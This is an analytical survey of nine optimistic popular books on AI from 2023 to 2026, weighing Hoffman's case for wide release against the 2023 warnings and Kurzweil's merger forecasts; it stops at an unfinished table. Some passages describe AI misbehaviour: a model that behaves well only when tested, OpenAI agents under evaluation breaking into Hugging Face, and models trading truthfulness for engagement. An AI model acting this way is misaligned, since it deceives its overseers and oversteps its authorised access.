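# Books that answer fears about AI with optimism, 2023–2026

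## Which books are these, and what warning were they answering?

Between March 2023 and October 2026, a small group of authors published nine popular books with the message that artificial intelligence will, or at least can, do people far more good than harm. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn, wrote the first, and later another with the technology writer Greg Beato. The others come from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google; Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School; Salman Khan, founder of the free online teaching site Khan Academy; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; Zack Kass, a former executive at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis with the journalist Steven Kotler.

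Their readers had begun to hear a much darker warning, that AI might escape human control and even end the human species. Some authors respond to that warning directly, and others mention it only briefly. Bostrom himself had done much to spread it.

### From chatbots to agents

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Its developers feed it very large amounts of writing, much of it from the public internet, and adjust it until it predicts well. Hoffman gives an example in his first book's introduction, which the venture capital firm Greylock also published online as *Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI*. He wrote that if someone asked the early ChatGPT for the fifth sentence of the Gettysburg Address, it would almost certainly return a sentence from the speech, though probably the wrong one. He guessed it would return the ninth, because people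 quote that sentence so often that it appears more in the training text. GPT-4, the next model, numbered the sentences in order and got the answer right. Hoffman still called it "a very sophisticated prediction machine" with no awareness.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, let people use a model of this kind through a chat window. It had more than a million registered users within five days and, by OpenAI's count, a hundred million monthly users by the start of February 2023. A person typed a question, the model replied, and the person decided what to do with the reply. By 2026 much of the interest had moved to AI agents, which are models that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In *Ethan Mollick’s Next Book* (2026), the technology blogger MacSparky describes agents as doing real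 work, sometimes better than people do it, so users now ask less about how to prompt AI and more about how to work alongside it.

That change matters for safety as well as office life. More than a hundred independent experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments. According to a summary by the German news site Heise, *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the scientists regard autonomous systems as especially risky because people find it harder to step in and limit the damage. They also describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks comes in, so a government can act too early and lock in ineffective measures, or wait for proof and leave people exposed.

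Writers of popular books have the same problem, and printing schedules add to the delay. Hoffman worried in 2022 that any book about AI would be out of date before he had started it. Penguin Random House's page for Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, carries praise from the internet pioneer Vint Cerf that includes the remark "It is only 2023". People who made promises about AI in 2023 or 2024 had mostly seen chatbots.

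### The warning, and how it reached the public

Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for an AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The warning is that a misaligned AI much more capable than people could be impossible to stop, because it would plan better than anyone who tried to correct it or switch it off. People who give this warning speak of catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of extinction or something as permanent.

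Bostrom set out the idea years before ChatGPT in *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller despite its academic style. But most people who read about it in a newspaper first did so in the spring of 2023, through two short texts.

The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, along with Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

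The letter first asked whether people should let AI flood the news with propaganda or automate away jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and then raised the risk that humanity might lose control of its civilization. Its first footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* next to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The letter thus drew on two groups of critics who often disagree, and the optimist authors would hear from both. Safety-side critics worry mainly that advanced AI may escape control or cause catastrophe, while ethics-side critics worry mainly about present harm, such as bias, lost work, surveillance and concentrated power.

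Objections arrived within days. Fortune (2023) quoted Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, who called the moratorium "a terrible idea". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI safety advocate, argued in *TIME* that the signers had not gone nearly far enough and that AI scaling should stop altogether (Aaronson, *If AI scaling is to be shut down*). The Future of Life Institute eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that many executives had privately wanted a pause but that competition had prevented it.

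The second text was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to place that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their support made it awkward to dismiss the warning as the fear of people who did not understand the technology. The statement proposed no pause, law or deadline, so people who disagreed completely about what to do could all sign it.

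One of them was Ray Kurzweil, who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. A month earlier, in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) had explained why he would not sign the pause letter. He called "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague a test to be practical. He also said that whoever agreed to a pause might fall far behind companies or countries that refused, and that a pause would hold up work in medicine, education and renewable energy. He thought more tailored measures could meet the signers' safety concerns, though his short letter does not say which, so his disagreement with them was largely about the remedy. He evidently accepted that AI might kill everyone and still wrote one of the most hopeful books on the subject.

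The safety side's demands have since grown. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

### The nine books

| Date | Book | Author | Publisher | Central promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
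| March 2023 | *Impromptu* | Reid Hoffman, "with GPT-4" | Dallepedia LLC | AI will amplify what people can do |
| 27 March 2024 | *Deep Utopia* | Nick Bostrom | Ideapress | None as such: if AI goes well, what is life for? |
| 2024 | *Co-Intelligence* | Ethan Mollick | Portfolio (Penguin Random House) | People work better with AI as a partner |
| 2024 | *Brave New Words* | Salman Khan | Viking (Penguin Random House) | AI tutors will transform education |
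| 2024 | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Ray Kurzweil | Viking (Penguin Random House) | People will merge with AI and be better off |
| 28 January 2025 | *Superagency* | Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato | Authors Equity | AI in everyone's hands gives everyone more agency |
| 13 January 2026 | *The Next Renaissance* | Zack Kass | Wiley | AI can renew work, schooling and culture |
| 14 April 2026 | *We Are as Gods* | Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler | Simon & Schuster | Abundance has arrived, and people can learn to cope with it |
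| 20 October 2026 | *Co-Existence* | Ethan Mollick | Portfolio (Penguin Random House) | People can keep an edge beside machines that are sometimes smarter |

Hoffman cannot have been answering the pause letter in *Impromptu*, the book in the first row. He announced it on 15 March 2023, a week before the date on the letter, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *First book written with GPT-4?* (2023) reproduces. In his introduction, he takes up worries about lost jobs, made-up facts, and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which had been insulting its users that February. The other eight books all came out after both the letter and the statement.

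Two of the nine books continue older projects. Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that people would merge with machines by about 2045 and multiply their intelligence, a turning point he calls the Singularity. Diamandis and Kotler argued in *Abundance* (2012) that technology would soon be able to meet everyone's basic needs.

### Four kinds of optimism

"Optimist" describes these authors only loosely. Some forecast that things will go well, some claim only that things can go well if people act, and some give practical advice that takes AI as a given. Bostrom assumes success in order to do philosophy. These claims need different evidence.

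Kurzweil is the clearest forecaster. He has said for more than two decades that AI will reach human level by 2029. Martine Rothblatt, a biotechnology executive who endorses his new book on the Penguin Random House page, concludes from it that the merger with AI is "inevitable" and that humanity will be much better for it. She also credits Kurzweil with facing each of the perils on the way. A forecast with a date has the merit that it can be proved wrong. Khan makes a smaller forecast in his subtitle, that AI will revolutionize education, and teachers can check it in a classroom.

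Diamandis and Kotler's *We Are as Gods* is harder to place. On its page for the book, Simon & Schuster makes the unqualified forecast that "Abundance is here", but a few lines earlier it warns that "Intelligence without wisdom leads to extinction". The book connects the two through self-help, leaving readers to supply the wisdom that the technology requires. According to the Kirkus review, Diamandis and Kotler think that human brains evolved for the savanna and now lag behind human tools, and they offer mental exercises to close the gap. The reviewer found the question of who will control the technology "conspicuously absent", which is a large omission for a book about godlike power.

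In the introduction to *Impromptu*, Hoffman writes that "if we make the right decisions, if we choose the right paths", AI will give people their biggest boost ever in the power to change the world for the better. In *Superagency*, he and Beato say more about which decisions they mean. According to Kirkus Reviews, they argue against "Gloomers" who favour official oversight, and defend permissionless innovation (letting developers build without asking for approval first), step-by-step development, and a tolerance for risk. The reviewer thought the case weak and its comparisons hasty, such as one between rules for language models and laws against robbery.

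Kass's optimism is also conditional, though less strongly so. Kirkus Reviews (2025) calls *The Next Renaissance* "guardedly optimistic" and reports that Kass acknowledges AI's use of electricity and water, the dependence of advanced AI on a single Dutch maker of an essential tool, and the likely loss of clerical and service work. He advises people to be courageous and curious, and to go outside.

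Conditional optimism is very hard to refute, because if AI turns out badly, the author can always answer that people chose badly. It is also less distinctive than it looks. The pause letter contains the sentence "Humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI", and Hoffman could have agreed with that. They disagree over the condition. The letter's signers wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system was safe before they built it, while Hoffman and Beato would rather release systems early, in steps, and learn from what goes wrong. The main question about *Superagency* is therefore whether its conditions would be enough, particularly for a mistake that nobody gets to correct.

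Mollick's two books are practical. On its Australian page for *Co-Existence*, Penguin distinguishes him from both "AI evangelists and AI doom-mongers". According to the Apple Books description, the book will help readers keep their own judgment, spot where human insight matters most and avoid relying too heavily on systems that persuade and imitate. This advice can be sound whether or not superintelligence is coming, so it is not evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

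The book still contains an implicit forecast. Mollick builds on what he calls the jagged frontier, the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that seem equally difficult but that it does badly. According to the copy on Penguin's New Zealand page for *Co-Existence*, this unevenness matters because if AI were better than people at everything, the outcome would be "total replacement". The partnership Mollick recommends therefore lasts only as long as there are tasks that AI does badly.

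Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* only partly belongs in this group. It asks readers to suppose that people have developed superintelligence safely and ethically and used it well. In the "solved world" that follows, technology and good government have removed every practical problem, and nobody's effort is needed for anything. Bostrom then asks what would give such a life meaning. He assumes this success and does not argue that it is likely. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) observes that Bostrom, having written about the existential threat from superintelligent AI, has turned to the "existentialist" one.

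Bostrom acknowledges that the solved world is not close. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Deep Utopia*, quotes his remark that "We appear in no imminent danger of running out of woe". It also quotes his comparison of the imagined utopia to a philosophical particle accelerator, which smashes ideas about value together to see what they contain. The premise offers no reassurance about the warning of 2023, because Bostrom sets that warning aside by assumption. His book belongs on the list because he takes the other authors' promises of abundant health, wealth and free time more literally than they do, and asks whether people would want what they had been given.

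## Does giving everyone access to AI make it safer?

In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato argue that AI's benefits are worth its risks, and that giving billions of people access to AI is the best way to make it safe. If they are right, the pause that signers of the 2023 letter asked for would have made AI more dangerous, because ordinary users would have had to wait longer to start finding faults in newer models.

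### What superagency means

Hoffman uses "agency" to mean people's ability to make choices and influence their own lives, and "superagency" to mean what happens when a technology strengthens that ability in millions of people at once. In a favourable review, the information architect Jorge Arango (2025) quotes the book's definition, in which people begin to operate at levels that "compound through society" once enough of them have the help of AI.

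Hoffman usually explains this with cars. In Marketplace's *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he said that a car lets its owner travel further, and that the owner also benefits from other people's cars, because a doctor who has one can make house calls. He expects AI to provide a medical assistant on every smartphone, which he thinks developers could build with existing models, and a tutor in every subject for people of every age.

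If a technology's benefits compound as more people get it, its harms may too. More cars, for example, can mean more people run over. Hoffman and Beato's idea of superagency does not show which will grow faster, so they need a separate argument about safety.

### Are there really four camps?

*Superagency*, by Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, sorts the people who argue about AI into four camps. Doomers believe that, at worst, superintelligent AI with its own goals could destroy humanity. Gloomers think that fear distracts from nearer harms, such as lost jobs, disinformation and bias. Zoomers expect the gains to far exceed the risks and want to go as fast as possible. Bloomers also expect large gains but want developers to take care. Hoffman counts himself a bloomer, a position that Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes as driving forward "while tapping the brakes".

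Hoffman does not use these names consistently. In the book, people who worry about jobs are gloomers. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, he put them among the doomers, along with people who fear military uses of AI. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), he said gloomers think AI is inevitable and will turn out badly. The Kirkus reviewer took gloomers to be people who favour official oversight, which fits poorly with that definition because few people would ask for oversight if they thought a bad outcome was inevitable.

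Hoffman also told that audience that doomers want to "do everything possible to stop AI", and that they chose the name themselves. Some do want to stop it, but the pause letter asked for only six months, and Kurzweil, an optimist, signed the extinction statement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but warns that it may become too capable for anyone to understand or control. The signers asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. They build AI, expect great good from it and share the doomers' central fear, so none of the four names fits them.

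The general public doesn't divide neatly into these camps either. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book compares the camps with a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, in which 38% of experts and 38% of the public said they were equally excited and concerned about AI. More than half of each group wanted more regulation, and more than half also doubted that government would regulate well.

Hoffman counts himself among the "bloomers", whose distinctive belief is that the "fastest and most effective way" to get safer AI is to open it to many users with different values and intentions. Arango quotes the passage, and many careful people would dispute it. By dividing people into camps such as doomers and bloomers, Hoffman makes his own position look like common sense. Almost nobody campaigns for careless development, so a reader may side with the bloomers before learning what they want done. Hoffman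 does talk to the people he calls doomers, and he says it is good that they make their case.

### Releasing first and repairing later

In the book's introduction, which Griscom published in *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, Hoffman writes that nobody can predict or control every consequence of AI, so it "makes the most sense to learn as we go". He calls this iterative deployment, a term he takes from OpenAI. A developer releases a model early, watches how people use it, fixes problems and releases a better one. According to Shortform, Hoffman and Beato say developers using this approach should start with small groups of users, decide how they will measure failure, keep people in charge throughout, and be ready to withdraw a system that causes problems.

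Permissionless innovation is a legal rule that lets developers build without prior approval. Its opposite is the precautionary principle, under which a developer must first show that a product is safe. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) compares the two to a green light and a red light, and notes that many arrangements lie in between.

Hoffman and Beato defend both ideas, but someone who agrees with them about learning from use could still want a regulator to approve each step. Drug companies also learn in stages, trying a medicine on a few people and then on more, and they need permission as they go. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) includes a similar objection to testing driverless cars on public roads, which is that a drug company cannot escape the rules on trials by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. The post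 itself describes the arguments on both sides as compelling.

He makes the alternative sound less reasonable than it is. In the Marketplace interview he compared the precautionary principle to refusing to drive to the supermarket until someone proves there is "zero chance of anything wrong". That standard is impossible to meet, but the pause letter's signers asked only for roughly the assurance that passengers expect from an airline.

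### What made cars safer

Hoffman and Beato also claim that innovation is a form of regulation, because developers who compete for customers will remove dangers without an official telling them to. Urban Lehner, a former *Wall Street Journal* correspondent who reviewed the book for Asia Times, retells one of their examples. Early motorists started their cars with a hand crank, which broke many wrists, arms and jaws. In 1911 Charles Kettering invented the electric starter. Cadillac offered it the next year, and it eventually became standard equipment.

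The podcast Bankless (2025), summarising an interview with Hoffman, lists seat belts and anti-lock brakes as devices that engineers invented by building cars and learning from their use. But inventing seat belts was not enough to get them into every car. Hoffman himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that "Industry pushed back" against them and that regulators had to insist.

Competition spread the starter but not the seat belt because it is good at removing faults that customers notice and mind. The starter spared drivers an unpleasant job every time they set out, and they could see that before they bought the car. A seat belt does nothing for most drivers on most days. Even defenders of light regulation concede that rules helped make cars safer. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, which argues for getting driverless cars onto the road,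 credits safety bumpers, seat belts and back-up cameras with making crashes rarer and less severe.

Rules for drivers lagged well behind the spread of cars in the United States. According to *Policy Partnerships*, a chapter of the business book *Intended Consequences*, the number of cars in the country rose from 200,000 to 2.5 million in the 1910s, but as late as 1930 twenty-eight states did not require drivers to have a licence. Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told a US Senate committee that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia. He attributed the difference to the greater care those countries take over road safety, not to self-driving cars.

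The car shows that society can learn from using a technology, but not that innovation produces safety by itself. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) makes the more moderate argument that American car regulation can support both safety and innovation as technology changes. Hoffman would probably agree, but doing both requires time and a regulator with real powers.

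Hoffman and Beato also cite the printing press, the power loom, the telephone and the mainframe computer, all of which frightened people who later got used to them. Hoffman asked several AI agents to criticise the draft as a historian of technology would, and most of them told him he was oversimplifying the steam engine. He replied that he was only trying to make his point and that a historian would need 400 pages. A larger problem is that society recovered from every disaster on his list, so the list is weak evidence about a technology that might do permanent harm. Hoffman says the printing press led to nearly a century of religious war, for example, but society recovered from that too.

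### The argument in four premises

Stripped of its history, the safety case depends on four claims.

1. Millions of users will find faults that a laboratory would miss.
2. Developers can repair the faults that users find.
3. Competition rewards the developers who repair them.
4. If careful developers hold back, less careful ones will take the lead.

Hoffman and Beato's case for wide access is strong when the problem is a chatbot that gives wrong advice. Users of the early ChatGPT quickly discovered that it invented legal cases and academic papers and stated them as fact. Those users tried more questions in the first week than any laboratory could have. OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, so it could change the model for everybody at once, and dissatisfied users could switch to a rival. Public use did more to address this problem than a six-month halt would have.

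Repairing faults does not always work. Shortform cites press reports from 2025 that the newest models of the time gave wrong answers to factual questions more often than their predecessors. Some faults also please customers, so a developer who repairs them can lose to competitors. Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design. In a debate with Hoffman in the center's *FEED DROP*, he described an experiment, *Moloch's Bargain*, in which AI models competed for attention on social media. The models had instructions to be truthful, but they produced 188% more disinformation, by his recollection, for a gain of about 8% in engagement.

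Raskin also pointed out that only the companies know how many suicides their chatbots have prevented or encouraged, and that they have reason not to find out, because knowing could make them legally liable. Even when millions of people use a chatbot, its faults may therefore be visible only to the company. The harm from giving a suicidal person wrong advice can't be undone either. Hoffman thought that chatbots had probably prevented more suicides than they had caused, but he said he agreed "1000%" that the law should make companies answer questions about such harms.

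If a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the person who gets this help will not report it as a fault. Millions of other users will never ask for it, so the first public sign of the problem may be an outbreak. Specialists can look for the danger before release by trying to get such help themselves, which is called red teaming, but then a few experts have found the fault and mass use has contributed nothing. Competition does not help much, because customers cannot compare products on a danger they never see, and spending an extra month looking for it delays a developer's release by a month.

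How the developer released the model determines whether anyone can repair the fault. If people use it through the company's website, the company can block the request or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, the developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies.

Although Reid Hoffman sat for eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that publishing a model's weights is unlike publishing software. People who read open software can find and fix its flaws, but they learn little from a model's weights, and a criminal could retrain the model to advise on making anthrax. "Let's not have that running around, please," he said. *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he granted that open models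 help researchers and said that data on how easily terrorists could retrain them did not yet exist. For the most dangerous capabilities, then, he wants evidence before release, as the precautionary principle requires.

A model that behaves well only when people test it is a harder case for his argument, though it doesn't count entirely against it. If a model can tell a test from real use, its bad behaviour would appear in real use, and wide release might catch what the laboratory missed. Small failures do sometimes come first. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR, and OpenAI called it a warning shot. But iterative deployment works on such a model only if it misbehaves while the stakes are still low. A model that behaved well until it could do something irreversible would pass through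 every round of release, and each round would give people more reason to trust it.

Asked about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025), Hoffman said that he compares risks with driving to the airport and does not worry much about anything in that range. If a risk is much bigger, he puts more energy into steering. This is a reasonable rule for one traveller, but people can make roads safer after each car crash, and nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Hoffman told Raskin that the chance of such a danger is "above zero" and that Hinton's estimate is far too high, which leaves a wide range of possible values.

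The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about restraint. Hoffman told Raskin that pause letters are "frankly dumb" because only conscientious developers obey them, so the people who care least end up designing the technology. This is a good objection to a voluntary pause by a few companies. It is weaker against a law that binds every developer in a country, and weaker still against a treaty that countries can check, although checking has its own drawbacks. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in November 2026, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Raskin replied to Hoffman that people who want to beat China imagine they are racing towards a weapon they can control, and that nobody has yet shown they can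 control it. If he is right, it matters much less who builds it first.

### What two developers did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The same month, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

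Hoffman could fairly call this iterative deployment, because Anthropic released the model in steps and gave the public access after two months. But Anthropic identified a danger and acted on it before the public used the model, and it chose the first users based on what they would do with it. The protection came from giving some people access first, which means making most people wait.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The company published the model's weights in early November.

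This release partly contradicts Hoffman and partly supports him. He expects that if American companies hold back, people who care less about safety will take the lead. Here a Chinese rival gave up some capability to limit misuse, though no treaty required it. But the restraint did not achieve much. The previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than the one it replaced, and it cannot take the model back, whatever it discovers later.

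Hoffman's best reply is that defenders need access too. Hospitals, town councils and the volunteers who maintain free software were unlikely to be on any company's list of selected partners, and attackers will not wait until they have access. If capable open-weight models are already in circulation, withholding better ones leaves ordinary defenders with worse tools than they could have had. Hoffman made a version of this case on 7 December 2026. *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he pointed to the October attacks that heated supermarket refrigerators across France. France blames a cyber unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it. Hoffman said he had no inside information, but thought the attackers had probably used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits. He proposed putting the most computing power and effort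 into defence.

This reply is persuasive for software, because a defender who finds a flaw can repair it and send the repair to everyone. Hoffman admitted that it works less well for encryption built into chips, which are slow to replace. It works worst for pathogens, because a vaccine takes time to test, make and deliver. Even for software, the reply supports giving defenders a new capability first, much as Anthropic did, but does not show that attackers and defenders should get it on the same day.

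### What reviewers made of it

The harshest reviewer, writing in Kirkus Reviews, accused Hoffman and Beato of promoting "industry-friendly ideas" and of trying to persuade readers that regulating the industry is undemocratic. The reviewer also found hyperbole and false dichotomies in the book and called it "largely sophomoric". The reviewer thought parts read as if AI had written them, and noted that Beato acknowledges "endless conversations" with chatbots while drafting.

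"Industry-friendly" is accurate, and Hoffman, who has money and board seats in the industry, anticipates the charge in his introduction. But an idea can suit an industry and still be right. The review also leaves out how much regulation Hoffman accepts. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which asked developers of the largest models to run safety teams and red teaming. He has also proposed that auditors check companies' safety work and that the government be able to see the results. A more damaging criticism is that he was content to go ahead without one of the safeguards he relied on. President Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day in office, about a week before the book came out. When Marketplace asked what this changed, Hoffman said that private industry now had even more responsibility to lead the way.

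Lehner liked the book but noted that Hoffman and Beato never say how serious the "Terminator scenario" is, or how to respond if the risk is more than negligible. He doubted that innovation alone could prevent it. People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?* likewise found that the book leaves the hardest questions unanswered. Lehner also wrote that he warmed to AI once he began using it to study Italian. His experience supports Hoffman and Beato's theory that access leads to acceptance, but it isn't evidence about safety, because a model with a hidden fault could teach Italian just as well.

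The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had signed the pause letter, wrote a blurb for the book's cover campaign. In it, he disagreed with some of the book's main arguments but hoped they were right.

### Hoffman in September 2026

Twenty months after the book, Hoffman wrote in an essay, *AI for All Americans* (2026), that there is "genuine existential risk" from AI and that it is "genuinely complicated". He was responding to a proposal from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow advances in the most powerful models, place independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordinate governments' safety requirements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Hoffman called Amodei's plan "a serious attempt to reconcile technological leadership with safety" and applauded its ideas.

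His position had shifted. Fortune (2023) reported that in September 2023 he called halting AI's progress "foolish" and "anti-humanist" and wanted development to go faster, if anything. In the Marketplace interview of January 2025, he described killer robots as a "very remote possibility". Now he accepted that companies and governments could negotiate the conditions under which AI is "safe enough to advance". That is hard to reconcile with permissionless innovation, because a developer who must meet negotiated conditions before advancing needs someone's permission.

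He had also changed his mind about who should have a say. He told Goldman in 2025 that "we all decide" is not how technology works and that, broadly, the market can choose. In the Masters of Scale episode *AI's new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, he called it "stupid thinking" to turn data centres away. But in the September essay, he wrote that communities beside a proposed data centre should decide whether a company builds it and on what terms, and that local governments should bargain hard for them in public.

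The essay replaces the four camps with two: extreme accelerationists, who think speed is safety, and extreme decelerationists, who want a moratorium. Hoffman again takes a position between them. He still rejects an absolute moratorium on the grounds that it would shift power to "less accountable hands", including China's. He asks instead for a "dual mandate" of prosperity for the many and American leadership in AI. He treats safety as a condition to meet while pursuing both goals, but racing to lead makes that condition harder to keep.

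He also still opposes slowing down. At the December event he rejected the hope that slowing down now would let people predict the future perfectly: "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities." But the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the option of gaining time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, not to make predictions. That work takes months however well anyone can predict the future.

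## Will people merge with AI by 2045, and would that make AI safe?

Hoffman and Beato expect people to make AI safer by using it, whereas Ray Kurzweil expects people to become part of it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Penguin Random House, 2024), he predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029, a date he has kept to since a 1999 book, and that people will connect their brains to AI during the 2030s. He thinks the combined mind will be millions of times more powerful than a brain alone by about 2045. If he is right, humanity and AI will not be separate sides, so people who fear a contest between them have misunderstood what is coming.

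### The six epochs

Kurzweil tells the history of the universe as a history of information, in six stages he calls epochs. Each grows out of the one before.

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms form, and later molecules complex enough to carry information.
2. Life: DNA holds the plan of a whole organism, and evolution can work on it.
3. Brains: animals store and process information during their own lives.
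4. Technology: people keep information outside their heads, first on papyrus and eventually in computers.
5. Merger: brain–computer interfaces join human thought to digital machines.
6. Expansion: intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", which computes as densely as matter can.

Kurzweil thinks humanity is now in the fourth epoch. He thinks the fifth will begin when an AI passes a demanding Turing test, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with the AI and with people cannot tell which is which.

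This scheme makes merger look like the natural next step in a very old process, but it doesn't show that merger will happen. The same history would fit a fifth epoch in which computers continue the process without people, which is roughly what critics concerned with AI safety fear. Kurzweil gets his dates from the falling price of computing.

### The law of accelerating returns

Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so each advance makes the next one easier. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. He measures it by how many calculations per second an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. On his graph, which runs from 1939 to 2023 and uses a scale where each step upward means a tenfold increase, the points lie close to a straight line. The trend continued as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation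 that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the later part of the graph.

Kurzweil estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, it would double 13.5 times in the 18 years from his 2005 book to 2023, where the graph ends, and so grow by a factor of about 11,600 (2^13.5). He reports that it grew by a factor of about 11,200, so his figures agree with each other.

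Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over twenty years:

| Doubling time | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 16 months (Kurzweil's figure) | about 33,000-fold |
| 1.4 years | about 20,000-fold |
| 18 months | about 10,000-fold |
| 2 years | about 1,000-fold |

The figures in Honigmann's Spectator review, *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* (2024), amount to a 4,000-fold gain since 2005, about a third of Kurzweil's figure.

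From 2023 to 2045, Kurzweil's rate gives another 16.5 doublings, or about a 93,000-fold increase. Someone who could afford one brain's worth of computing in 2023 could afford 93,000 brains' worth in 2045. But Kurzweil promises "many millions-fold", so better software or much more money would have to make up the difference. He told a conference in Barcelona in March 2025 that he counts software gains on top of hardware gains, according to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil* on the site LifeArchitect.

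Kurzweil has also promised a larger increase. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticises him in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of *More Everything Forever* (2025), and quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. That is a thousand times the earlier figure, though the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would take more than thirteen years at Kurzweil's rate, but he gives 2045 as the date for both.

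Becker mainly disputes the curve itself. The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *Book Review*, calls the chapter the most thorough demolition of Kurzweil's singularity that he has read. According to Karpf, Becker shows that Kurzweil and his followers misread Moore's law and make a category error about the pace of innovation. Moore's law describes what chipmakers achieved by spending more and more. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took about eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Kurzweil can reply that AI will now do the extra research. That is plausible for designing chips, but less so for building chip factories.

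Becker also reports that in 2010 Kurzweil scored his own predictions as 86% accurate, and that some independent estimates were much lower. Critics tend to rate his predictions about computing more favourably. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a mostly sceptical review, concludes that many of his long-range claims about computing power "have landed on dimes".

### What cheaper computing cannot supply

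The price of computing is good evidence for some of Kurzweil's forecasts and very little evidence for others.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | What cheaper computing supplies | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
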